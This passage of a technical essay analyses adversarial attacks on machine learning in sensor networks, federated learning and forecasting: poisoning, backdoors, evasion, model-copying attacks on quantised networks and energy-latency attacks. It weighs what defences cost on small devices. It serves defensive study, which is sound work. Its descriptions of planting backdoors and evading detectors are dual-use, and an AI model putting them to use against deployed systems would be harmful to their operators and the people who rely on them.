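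A service could also compare GenCast's forecast with one from a traditional physics model. If it does so only when GenCast predicts extreme weather, it will miss every storm that an attack hides. If it always runs both, it still has to decide which to believe when they disagree, and GenCast sometimes predicts real extremes earlier than the physics model. The comparison should work best against attacks that exploit a quirk of the network, which *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) distinguishes from physically plausible changes to the atmosphere. Given the false observations from such an attack, a physics model should still predict the original weather, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this.

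### From satellites to cheap sensors

Satellites are few, expensive and well guarded, so the likely attackers are governments, insiders and very capable intruders. But a satellite in polar orbit passes over the whole Earth about every 12 hours, so its data can influence every part of the forecast grid. A cheap thermometer on a lamp post influences only one street, so an attacker would need many thermometers or false accounts to gain comparable reach over a city's network.

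Most ground networks also give the attacker fewer values to change. In the simple model above, a calculated attack on a forecast based on 20 thermometers has only about 4.5 times the effect of random noise of the same size. This ratio depends on the number of values, not the number of devices. If the vibration sensor on the pump records 10,000 values a second, the ratio for each one-second reading is about 100, and the attacker has to control only that sensor.

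Attackers have other advantages with sensors on the ground. Anyone can walk up to a thermometer on a lamp post. Readings from cheap sensors differ more even without tampering, so an operator has to tolerate larger differences. Many of these sensors also have no others close by for comparison. An attacker who wants a single street to appear two degrees warmer may not need to know anything about the model, because warming the street's only thermometer by two degrees is enough.

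## Why stopping one kind of attack does not stop the other

The attackers in the five cases had very different access, and most knew more than a real attacker would. The table compares the main experiments. In the crowd-sensing column, the attack comes from Miao and colleagues and the defence from Fang and colleagues. The intrusion-detection column relies mostly on Fenaux and colleagues, whose experiments used photographs rather than network traffic.

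| | Crowd-sensing | Traffic prediction | Intrusion detection | Camera | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Accounts that submit answers | Training records | Devices that send updates | Pictures on their way to the detector | Observations, or the grid made from them |
| Knowledge assumed | The algorithm and all honest answers (only some in one test) | Everything for lane changes; only their own data for phone traffic | Everything, including each honest update | The exact detector | The whole forecasting model |
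| Number of attackers | 4 or 5 false accounts against 30 honest people | 4 altered records for lane changes; 20 of 100 stations for phone traffic | 1 to 4 of 20 devices, against a single defence | One source of altered pictures | One satellite, by assumption |
| Persistence | As long as the result stays in use, or a model trained on it | Until retraining on clean data | Until repair, though many backdoors fade once the attackers stop taking part | While the pictures keep coming and the queue lasts | One forecast, unless the attacker repeats it |
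| Visible symptom | Usually none, because the organiser doesn't know the true answers | Larger errors for phone traffic; not measured for lane changes | Low accuracy, or one kind of input that always passes | Delay, phantom boxes and often missed objects | A believable false forecast, or a missing warning |
| Best defence shown | Removing the most influential contributors | Comparison with secure roadside sensors | A filter, then fine-tuning on clean data | A limit on boxes, or training on attacked pictures | None tested successfully; trusted sources proposed |
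| Its weakness | The organiser must know how many accounts are false | Few roads have the sensors | Lower accuracy; tested only against backdoors | Lost detections, or lower accuracy on clean pictures | Fewer sources may make forecasts worse, and insiders remain |

How long the damage lasts depends on whether the attacker alters training data or inputs, not on their goal. The same access can also serve either goal. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can steer a lane-change model towards chosen parameters could instead minimise

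$$G(x) = -\,\|S(x)-S(\bar x)\|,$$

which pushes $S(x)$, the parameters learned from the altered data $x$, as far as possible from those learned from the original data $\bar x$. The attacker changes one expression and keeps the rest of the method, but the operator has to look for a different symptom.

Neither kind of attack consistently needs more attackers than the other. Vassilev and colleagues note that lowering the accuracy of a model trained by federated learning usually takes a large share of the devices, while Fenaux and colleagues planted a backdoor with one device in 20. In the crowd-sensing experiment, however, the targeted attack was harder.

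The difference probably lies in how much honest data the attacker has to overcome. Every question in that experiment had honest answers, which the false workers had to outweigh. A neural network also has to handle inputs for which honest devices have hardly any data. Zhang and colleagues describe two backdoors that exploit this. One, Neurotoxin, mainly changes parameters that honest updates barely alter. The other uses inputs that seldom occur in training or test data, such as digits in historical handwriting.

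### How many labelled readings it takes

The pump detector normally labels 95% of readings correctly, so an engineer who checks 50 readings by hand should expect 2.5 errors. After an availability attack that lowers accuracy to 60%, the expected number rises to 20. If the engineer treats ten or more errors as an alarm, a healthy detector will cause a false alarm about once in 6,000 checks, and the attack will go unnoticed in fewer than one in 1,000 checks.

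Now suppose that an attacker makes the detector miss every fault on one pump, and that these readings make up 0.5% of the data. A random sample of $n$ readings contains none of them with probability $0.995^n$. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the engineer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 598$$

readings. With 50 readings, the chance is only 22%.

Even 600 readings don't reveal the attack, because they contain about 30 ordinary errors and one more doesn't stand out. If the engineer looks only at overall accuracy and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the attack, the engineer needs about 21,500 labelled readings to distinguish 94.5% from 95%. By the same standard, 14 readings are enough to notice a fall to 60%.

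Choosing the readings deliberately cuts the number needed from 21,500 to 300. Suppose the company has 100 pumps and the engineer tests the detector on three confirmed faults from each. A healthy detector has a 0.05³ chance, or about one in 8,000, of missing all three at a given pump, so the risk of a false alarm at any of the 100 pumps is just over 1%. At the attacked pump, the detector misses all three. However, the engineer has to group the data the same way the attacker did. A test by pump may miss an attack that hides faults only at night, or only at one motor speed.

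The confirmed faults may also be missing. The company gets its labels from repair records, and it sends no crew to a pump that the detector labels "normal", so a fault hidden by a successful targeted attack stays out of the records until the pump breaks. A crowd-sensing organiser can't measure accuracy at all without already knowing the answers to some of the questions.

Testing a model on more readings will not reveal a backdoor if none of them contain its trigger, because the model handles those readings normally. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods that search for the trigger itself, a pattern that reliably changes the output. Most of these methods assume that the trigger has a fixed form and position, which is not true of a trigger that changes with the input. Most were also designed for image classifiers.

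### Correct answers that arrive too late

An energy-latency attack can pass both accuracy tests because it can leave every label unchanged. The defender can still detect it by timing a single input, without knowing the correct label. This is a major advantage because, in operation, the defender can measure the time and energy used by every input but can check only a few of the answers.

An attack may not show up in all three of the obvious signals. If it slows the pump detector from 0.4 to 1.2 seconds per reading, and a new reading arrives every second, the queue grows by one reading every six seconds. At 0.8 seconds, the queue stays empty even though the time has doubled, so an operator who watches only the queue will miss the attack. On a chip where skipping zeros saves energy but not time, the operator has to measure power. Averages can also hide an attack that makes one input in a thousand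 very slow, so the operator should record the slowest inputs as well.

None of these measurements proves an attack, because a crowded street also produces many boxes. Under many of the camera attacks, the detector would fail an ordinary accuracy test anyway, because it missed most of the real objects.

### Unusual data and the two goals together

Defences that remove outliers also remove unusual but honest data. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off for both kinds of attack by testing defences on handwritten digits. The table gives their results, averaged over two training methods, for devices with similar data ("even") and devices with different mixtures of digits ("uneven"). DnC is a filter that finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those furthest along it.

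| Rule | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, even | The same, uneven | Success of targeted attacks, even | The same, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73% | 52% | 84% | 69% |
| Krum | 71% | 46% | 16% | 42% |
| DnC | 96% | 70% | 49% | 58% |
| FLAME | 90% | 63% | 9% | 35% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% | 21% | 17% |

On evenly distributed data, DnC was the best of these rules against untargeted attacks, but it still let about half of targeted attacks succeed. FLAME did well against both, so one defence can work against both kinds of attack when honest devices resemble each other. On unevenly distributed data, FLAME did much worse against both, while the performance of FLTrust, which uses clean data on the server, hardly changed.

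The conflict therefore arises partly because some defences rely only on the devices' contributions. FLTrust also uses data held by the server, but these must resemble the devices' data. Each run contained only one attack, so the results don't show what happens when some devices try to ruin the model while others plant a backdoor. Fenaux and colleagues' combined defences also worked when the data were uneven, but they were tested only against backdoors. One of them combines Krum with fine-tuning, and plain Krum's low accuracy in the table suggests that this combination should be tested against untargeted attacks too.

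Better design can't remove all of the conflict. Suppose a company has 40 readings from a new kind of pump labelled "fault" and 40 almost identical ones labelled "normal", and one group is false. The data look the same whichever group is false, so no algorithm can tell which it is from these readings alone. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Jagielski and colleagues that some poisoning of subpopulations is impossible to defend against. They also cite a result that a defender can't distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without assuming something about the attack. A defender who assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature can find and remove the poisoned examples, but an attacker may be able to plant a weaker backdoor.

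Some defences do offer guarantees against both kinds of attack. In one kind that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the operator splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 101 parts, a false record can affect only one vote. If an input gets 70 votes for "fault" and 31 for "normal", an attacker needs at least 20 false records to reverse the result, whatever their goal. But if only 50 genuine records show a rare fault, more than half the models are trained on none of them and the rest usually on only one or two, so the models may not learn to recognise the fault even without an attack.

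Differential privacy limits influence in another way, by adding noise during training. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon$, one record can make training at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely to produce any given model, and $k$ records at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 for one false record but 148 for fifty. The same limit applies to fifty honest records of a rare fault. Privacy noise strengthened the attacks on crowd-sensing because the false accounts could skip it, but the attacker cannot skip it here because the operator adds it.

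### Limits on work and hidden contributions

Limiting how much work a system does can make it discard detections, and a lower limit discards more. One tracking system lost most of its detections under a cap of ten boxes because that cap was too low for its detector. A cap above the number of boxes the detector produces in the busiest ordinary scene would have discarded nothing on clean pictures.

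During an attack, some loss may be unavoidable because high-scoring phantoms take up places under the cap. If the system has a deadline, as in a car that has to brake, raising the cap helps only until the system runs out of time. It must then recognise the phantoms, get faster hardware or drop something. A system without a deadline, such as one that counts yesterday's vehicles for a city, can store the pictures and finish later.

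Hiding contributions conflicts with inspecting them because a server that sees only their sum can't recover the individual contributions, however good its filter is. But zero-knowledge proofs can check any condition that the operator can state precisely in advance, such as a limit on a contribution's length. For these conditions, privacy and security are compatible, and the obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require.

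Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces an attack discovered while the model is in use back to the training examples that caused it. Such an investigation is harder if the server has stored only sums, because it has no individual contributions to examine. The operator can restore an older model, but may not know which gateway to exclude before training again.

### Are these attacks harder to stop than untargeted evasion?

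A defence against evasion that prevents every wrong label within a given distance also prevents the particular wrong label that a targeted attacker wants. Similarly, an attacker who can't move the predicted wind by more than a harmless amount can't make the model predict a false storm. Imgrund and colleagues consider that adversarial training probably takes too much computation for weather models, and note that models with proven robustness aren't yet available for forecasting. Both problems apply equally to defending against an attacker who wants any wrong forecast.

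Energy-latency attacks are in one respect easier to stop, because a cap placed before the slow stage limits processing time even under future attacks. Guarantees against wrong answers are much harder to obtain. Randomized smoothing, which returns the most likely label when random noise is added to an input, can prove that small changes won't alter the output, but typically only for some inputs. Formal verification, which proves such properties directly from the network's calculations, doesn't scale well to large networks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a cap limits only the time and doesn't ensure correct answers.

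Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy is also often easier to handle than evasion. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, and the operator can then restore an older model. Simple rules are enough when there are few attackers, as Shejwalkar and colleagues found for norm clipping. These advantages disappear if half the gateways are malicious, or if a new service has no earlier accuracy to compare against.

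Untargeted evasion is far from solved. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences with attacks tailored to them. Adversarial training helps but usually lowers accuracy on clean data. Evasion also requires less access than poisoning. The identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some with masks or deepfakes. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice and list only a few real incidents. In one, attackers submitted many variants of a ransomware program to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which then misclassified that family of ransomware.

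The claim is best supported for backdoors and for targeted poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call "notoriously challenging to defend against". A planted behaviour can remain in the model through thousands of uses without an ordinary test revealing it. But "harder" here mainly means harder to detect. None of the experiments in the five cases gave a defender the same system and resources against both untargeted evasion and targeted poisoning, so they can't show which is harder to prevent.

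## What defences cost on small devices

Most of the defences described so far ran on graphics cards or on computers made for robots. Many sensors have only a microcontroller, a single chip with a slow processor and very little memory. The table compares approximate figures for a common microcontroller, a small computer often used as a gateway, and a recent phone.

| | Microcontroller (STM32F303) | Gateway (Raspberry Pi 4) | Phone |
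|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 48 kB | 1 to 8 GB | 8 to 16 GB |
| Storage | 256 kB | 32 GB or more | 128 GB or more |
| Multiplications per second, at best | 0.1 billion | 20 billion | Tens of trillions, on its AI accelerator |
| Power when busy | 0.1 W | 3 to 6 W | 3 to 5 W |
| Energy supply | Often a coin cell, 2,430 J | Mains | Battery, 70,000 J, recharged daily |

Some newer microcontrollers contain an accelerator for neural networks. The STM32N6, for example, has 4.2 MB of working memory and can do 600 billion operations a second. But a company that has just fitted a hundred pumps with sensors won't replace the sensors just because a better chip has come out. Phones have plenty of computing power, but their owners notice battery drain. A defence that drew an extra watt continuously would empty a full battery in about 19 hours by itself.

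### A thousand copies of every reading

In randomised smoothing, the device adds random noise to many copies of a reading, runs the network on each copy and outputs the label with the most votes. If the winning label would get at least a share $p$ of the votes in the long run, with $p$ above one half, then no change to the reading shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. The device can only estimate $p$ from the copies it has run, so more copies allow a stronger guarantee.

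Suppose a battery-powered pump sensor takes one reading a minute, and its neural network needs 1 mJ and 10 ms to process each one. The network therefore uses 1.44 J a day, so a coin cell lasts 4.6 years. The table shows the effect of smoothing if all the copies agree and the guarantee has to hold with 99.9% confidence.

| Copies | Energy per reading | Time per reading | Battery life | Guaranteed distance |
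|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mJ | 10 ms | 4.6 years | None |
| 100 | 0.1 J | 1 s | 17 days | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 1 J | 10 s | 1.7 days | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 100 J | 17 minutes | 24 readings | 3.8σ |

With 1,000 copies, the sensor uses 1,440 J a day. These figures count only the energy used to run the network, so a real battery would run out sooner. A coin cell would also struggle to deliver 33 mA for ten seconds at a time. Smoothing therefore protects the correctness of the labels but makes the sensor unavailable. This defence multiplies energy use by 1,000, whereas sponge poisoning raised it by at most 57%.

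Cutting the number of copies from 1,000 to 100 saves 90% of the energy and shortens the guaranteed distance by only 39%. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that stop once the vote is clear enough, or use fewer copies for easy inputs. If only one reading in 100 needed all 1,000 copies, the battery would last about five months. However, these methods reduce only the average energy use. An attacker who sends ambiguous readings can make the device run the maximum number of copies every time, so the defence gives attackers a new way to mount an energy-latency attack.

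Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed smoothing on real devices. Processing 100,000 noisy copies of one small photograph took 690.9 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, even with a compact network, and 91.8 seconds on a Jetson Orin Nano with a much deeper one. Their method runs the network once and approximates the effect of noise on its output, which reduced the times to 1.4 seconds on the Pi and 2.8 seconds on the Jetson.

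The speed is impressive, but the guarantee is doubtful because it depends on that approximation. In one test, ordinary smoothing certified the correct label for only 8.4% of photographs when the network had been trained without noise, and 63.4% when it had been trained with noise. The fast method certified 85.4% for a network trained without noise. Both methods are supposed to estimate the same vote, so the approximation apparently misses most of the harm the noise does.

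### Where the other costs fall

Nearly all the computation for smoothing runs on the device. Other defences run more of their computation on the server, or need more memory or data instead. The table gives a rough comparison for the same pump sensor.

| Defence | Protects against | Extra work on the device | Extra memory on the device | Work on the server | Data needed | Communication and updates |
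|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | None | None, unless the network has to grow | About 11 times normal training, with a ten-step attack | The usual labelled data | A new model for each new kind of attack |
| Randomised smoothing | Evasion by small changes | One run per copy | Very little | Training with noise | The usual labelled data | One new model |
| Separate detector | Evasion | From a few per cent to many times the original | From 10 kB to many megabytes | Usually little | Clean examples, often for every label | New calibration after changes |
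| 101 models trained on separate data | Data poisoning | 100 extra runs | 100 extra models | About the same as training one model | Enough labelled data for 101 parts | 101 models to send |
| Backdoor scanning | Backdoors | None | None | A long search for each model | Some clean examples | A new scan for every version |
| Data cleaning | Data poisoning | None, unless it has to send raw data | None | A check of every record | Usually trusted, labelled examples | A new model after retraining |

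Adversarial training suits small devices in that the finished network can be as fast as before. Its main drawback is lower accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained models with normally trained ones of the same design and found mean accuracy losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, or 4.0 to 14.0 points among models whose normal accuracy was known exactly. A loss of 4 points would give the pump detector 400 more errors in 10,000 readings. The targeted attack in the first example caused 50, though all were on one pump.

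Small networks also gain less from this training. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), large and carefully designed networks usually withstand attacks much better than compact ones trained in the same way. The server can train a large network first and then train the small one to imitate it, but this doesn't always transfer the robustness. However, *GRAPE* (2026) cites experiments in which shrinking the last part of a network made it more robust.

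A backdoor scan would use too much energy to run on the sensor. Suppose the scan tries 1,000 adjustments to a possible trigger for each of ten labels, and tests each adjustment on 100 clean readings. That makes a million runs, and each also needs a backward pass through the network to find the next adjustment. At 3 mJ per run, the scan would use 3,000 J, more than the coin cell holds. The server can run the scan once for all the sensors. It should scan the compressed version of the network that the sensors will run, because compression changes the parameters.

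Sponge poisoning is hard to repair even on a server. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that a victim can reverse the attack's objective and retrain the model to use less energy. But they concluded that this retraining may be too expensive for most users. Many victims paid someone else to train the model because they couldn't afford to do it themselves. Measuring energy use before accepting the model helps only partly, since the attacker can tune the attack to stay just below the customer's limit.

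### Storing the network in fewer bits

Most networks on microcontrollers store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, a technique called quantisation. This cuts the memory for parameters to a quarter and lets simpler circuits do the calculations. According to *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), developers usually optimise and quantise the network first, then adapt it to the particular chip.

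For a while, quantisation also seemed to protect networks without using extra resources. In earlier tests, an attack called ZOO lowered the accuracy of a full-precision photograph classifier from 88.3% to 24.7%, but left the 8-bit quantised version at 87.5%. ZOO makes tiny changes to a picture and observes how the network's scores respond. A quantised network's scores move in steps, so a tiny change often has no effect and the attacker learns nothing from it.

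Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, got around this by querying the 8-bit network with 50,000 pictures and training a full-precision copy on its labels. The copy gave the same label as the original for about five pictures in six. In an untargeted evasion attack, pictures altered to make the copy misclassify them lowered the original's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%.

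They conclude that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantised networks. But in their own results, the full-precision version's accuracy fell almost as far, from 84.8% to 40.2%, so quantisation had probably hidden a weakness that both versions share. The attack was much less effective on a two-label network that detects people, where it cut accuracy from 86.1% to 73.4% at most.

The attacker needs access to one device to feed it pictures in place of the camera's. The researchers timed 1,000 queries and estimated that 50,000 would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three common boards. They would take 35 days on the pump sensor, which wakes once a minute. But afterwards, the attacker can use the copy to attack every device that runs the same model.

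### A second opinion on every reading

A separate detector looks for signs that someone has altered an input. Many detectors are far larger than the network they protect. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that detectors built on large pre-trained models have 3.21 to more than 200 times as many parameters as the original classifier. Other detectors compare each input with stored examples. If each example is a list of 1,024 four-byte numbers, a thousand examples take 4 MB, 16 times the storage of the microcontroller above.

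*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects altered inputs without a second network by measuring the chip's power draw. An altered input activates unusual neurons, which slightly changes the power that the last layer uses. The chip records its power draw as a trace of 5,000 values and compares it with a clean trace for the same label. On two microcontrollers, detection added about 1.64 ms to an inference time of 0.96 ms. In 318,400 tests, the detector missed 40 altered inputs and raised no false alarms.

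Most of the extra time depends on the length of the trace, not the size of the network. If the pump sensor spent the same 1.64 ms at the same power, its battery life would fall from 4.6 to about 4.0 years, which is acceptable. Memory is a bigger problem. A trace takes 10 kB, and the chip has to store one for each label, so ten labels would need 100 kB if the traces are kept at full length. Moving the analysis to a second board saves this memory, but sending the trace over a slow connection would take most of a second.

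The detector treats a reading as altered if a trace that unusual would occur less than once in 100,000 clean readings. At one reading a minute, each sensor would still raise about five false alarms a year, and a fleet of 10,000 sensors would raise more than 50,000. Heat and ageing also change a chip's power draw, so the operator has to recalibrate the detector from time to time.

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the detector and its threshold and weakens a strong change to the input until the detector no longer raises an alarm. In all 500 runs of each attack, the change was by then too weak to cause a wrong label. This is encouraging, but the attacker adjusted only the strength of the change. A more adaptive attacker would look for a change that produces both a wrong label and a normal power trace, and nobody has shown that this is impossible.

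Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data protects against poisoning instead. With the 101 models of the earlier example, the sensor would do 101 times the work and its battery would last about 17 days. At 50 kB each, the models would need about 5 MB. Training them all takes roughly as much computation as training one model on the full data, because each uses only about 1% of it. To spare the sensor, the server could run the vote and use the winning labels to train a single small model for it. The guarantee would then cover those labels, but not the small model's answers.

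### Sending the readings elsewhere

A sensor can also send its readings to a larger computer for checking. Suppose each reading contains 10,000 values of two bytes, and the radio uses 30 mW to send a million bits a second. Sending one reading then takes 0.16 seconds and 4.8 mJ. That is almost five times the energy of running the network, but less than a twentieth of the energy needed to smooth the reading with 100 copies. Offloading therefore makes sense only for defences that need a lot of computation.

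Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this with large language models in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*. They took motion data from phones and watches, labelled with activities such as "walking" or "sitting", and replaced the labels with false ones. A language model had to detect labels that didn't match the movements and suggest the right ones. The table shows the share of detected false labels that were corrected properly, except for the local methods, where it shows the share of false labels handled correctly.

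| Method | MotionSense | HHAR | WISDM | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a few examples | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12 to 21 s |
| Nearest neighbours, run locally | 100% | 100% | 63% | 0.01 s |
| LSTM network, run locally | 83% | 74% | 80% | 0.01 s |

The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a reading the label of the most similar stored readings, did as well as GPT-4 on two of the three datasets and was over a thousand times faster. Mithsara and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-4 outperformed the traditional methods on all three. The nearest-neighbour method needed 40,915 labelled samples for each activity, while GPT-4 needed three examples. Someone launching a new kind of wearable may not have that much labelled data.

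The experiment can't show whether the method is safe to use, because every test sample had a false label. A program that called all labels false would have detected 100% of them. In normal use nearly all labels are correct, so a low false-alarm rate could still spoil more labels than the attacker did.

The phones in one dataset recorded 50 samples a second, so a segment of 100 samples lasts two seconds. GPT-4 took about 20 seconds to check each segment, which is too slow for a live warning but acceptable for cleaning training data overnight. The language models in the study are now several generations old. Newer ones may be faster and more accurate, but they would still need access to the data.

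Each request sends a person's movements to another company. Mithsara and colleagues give the probability that someone intercepts at least one of $m$ requests as

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^m,$$

where $p$ is the probability for a single request. Even if $p$ is only one in a million, a device that sends one request a minute has a 41% chance of a leak within a year. The company that runs the model receives all the data in any case.

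Offloading also makes the defence depend on the connection. If the device waits for an answer before acting, jamming the radio is an availability attack. If it acts without waiting, jamming prevents the check, and the attacker can then carry out a targeted attack.

### How seldom anyone tests this

Few studies measure the overhead of defences on small devices. Alsaidlani and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of industrial systems and found only one that reported a concrete physical timing, an update time of 0.093 seconds on a motor. Some others reported training or communication overhead, but none measured a defence on a particular class of small device, such as the microcontrollers above. One anomaly detector needed 20 to 21 seconds per prediction, which is too slow to stop a machine in time.

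The strongest defences in the review also tended to be the most demanding. One of them, STRIP combined with an image generator, cut the success rate of backdoors from at least 98% to at most 3%. STRIP lays other images over the input and checks whether the label changes. If the label rarely changes, a trigger is probably controlling it. With ten overlays per input, the pump sensor would do eleven times its normal work and its battery would last five months.

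Most of the studies used fixed attacks that don't adapt to the defence. Alsaidlani and colleagues add that the reported successes can't be compared, because each defence faced attacks of different kinds and strengths. One intrusion detector had an F1 score of 98.09% in ordinary tests but only 43.6% against traffic that an attacker had generated to deceive it, so a company can't use the ordinary score to predict how the detector will perform under attack.

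*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of models that run on phones and other small devices. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks such as evasion, but none of the defence papers did. Half of the defences protected the model from theft, although only a quarter of the attack papers were about theft. General research on evasion has produced many defences, but hardly anyone has adapted them to these devices, perhaps because companies are more willing to pay to protect their own property than to protect their customers' readings.

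### Ten years on a pump

A phone gets updates every few weeks and its owner replaces it after a few years, but a pump sensor may stay in place for ten years. If the sensor's radio network lets it receive ten messages a day, each with 50 bytes of data, sending it a new 100 kB model would take 200 days. The sensor also has to store both models so that it can return to the old one if the new one fails, which takes most of its 256 kB of storage. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update.

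An attacker who has copied the model can keep using it until every sensor has the new version. Updating every sensor may still not be enough to stop the attacks, since attacks designed against one network often work on another. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) notes that attacks prepared on powerful computers also work on small boards such as the ESP32 and the Raspberry Pi.

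Over ten years, the company will probably buy several types of sensor with different chips. Each type needs its own compressed network, and a defence that works on one may fail on another. The pumps also wear, and a worn bearing sounds different from a new one, so a defence that relies on clean examples from the first year may treat genuine readings as suspicious in the eighth.

The power-based detector assumes that the attacker has no access to the hardware. That assumption is safer for a locked control room than for a pump beside a footpath, where anyone who can reach the pump can also open the sensor. According to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved software, is practical on microcontrollers, but TLS, the usual encryption for internet traffic, is infeasible. The claim about TLS is too broad, as many Wi-Fi microcontrollers use it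 every day.

### Dividing the checks

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they act on the training data, the devices' updates, the shared model or the server. A waterworks with 100 pumps can divide its checks similarly, according to the energy and information available at each place.

The sensor has little energy, so it should do only the work that must be done on the device. It can reject physically impossible values, refuse any model without the company's digital signature and limit how much computation it does. Checking 10,000 values against fixed limits takes a few hundredths of a millijoule. The company can also train the network adversarially if it accepts the loss of accuracy.

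The gateway has mains power and receives data from all the sensors. It can compare a pump's vibration with the current its motor draws, and record how long each label takes to arrive. It can also audit the sensors by requesting the complete reading behind one label in 100. It should choose the label at random, and only after the sensor has reported it, so that a manipulated sensor can't prepare for the audit. With the audits and the simple checks, the sensor's battery still lasts about 4.3 years.

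Suppose an attacker has made the sensor label every reading from a failing pump "normal". After five hours, or 300 readings, there is a 95% chance that the gateway has audited at least one. The gateway sends each audited reading to a larger model on the server, which may recognise the fault. A single disagreement between the two models is weak evidence of an attack, because the small network is wrong 5% of the time anyway. But the gateway audits each sensor about 14 times a day, and the models would disagree on nearly all the audited readings from the failing pump.

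If the company sends an engineer whenever five audits of one pump disagree in a day, ordinary errors would cause about one needless visit every three weeks across all 100 pumps. That assumes the errors are independent and the larger model is right. Real errors often cluster, so the company would have to adjust the threshold.

The gateway could also smooth the roughly 1,440 readings audited each day. At the speed Lin and colleagues measured, a Raspberry Pi could process 1,000 copies of each in less than three hours. Smoothing every reading from all the sensors would take the Pi more than eleven days for each day of data.

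The server does the work needed once per model: adversarial training, scanning for backdoors and cleaning the repair records before the monthly retraining. If the gateways train the model together, the server also applies robust aggregation. It should keep older models and their training data so that the company can go back to them after an attack.

An audit can't reveal a false reading if the attacker tampers with the sensor itself, for example by damping its housing. Even the larger model would classify the complete reading as normal, and only a separate instrument, such as the motor's current meter, could show that it was false. The company also has to decide how to respond to a missing audit. Sending an engineer each time would let anyone with a radio jammer keep the engineers busy, but ignoring missing audits would let an attacker hide a failing pump. The better choice depends on whether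 a needless visit or a broken pump costs more.
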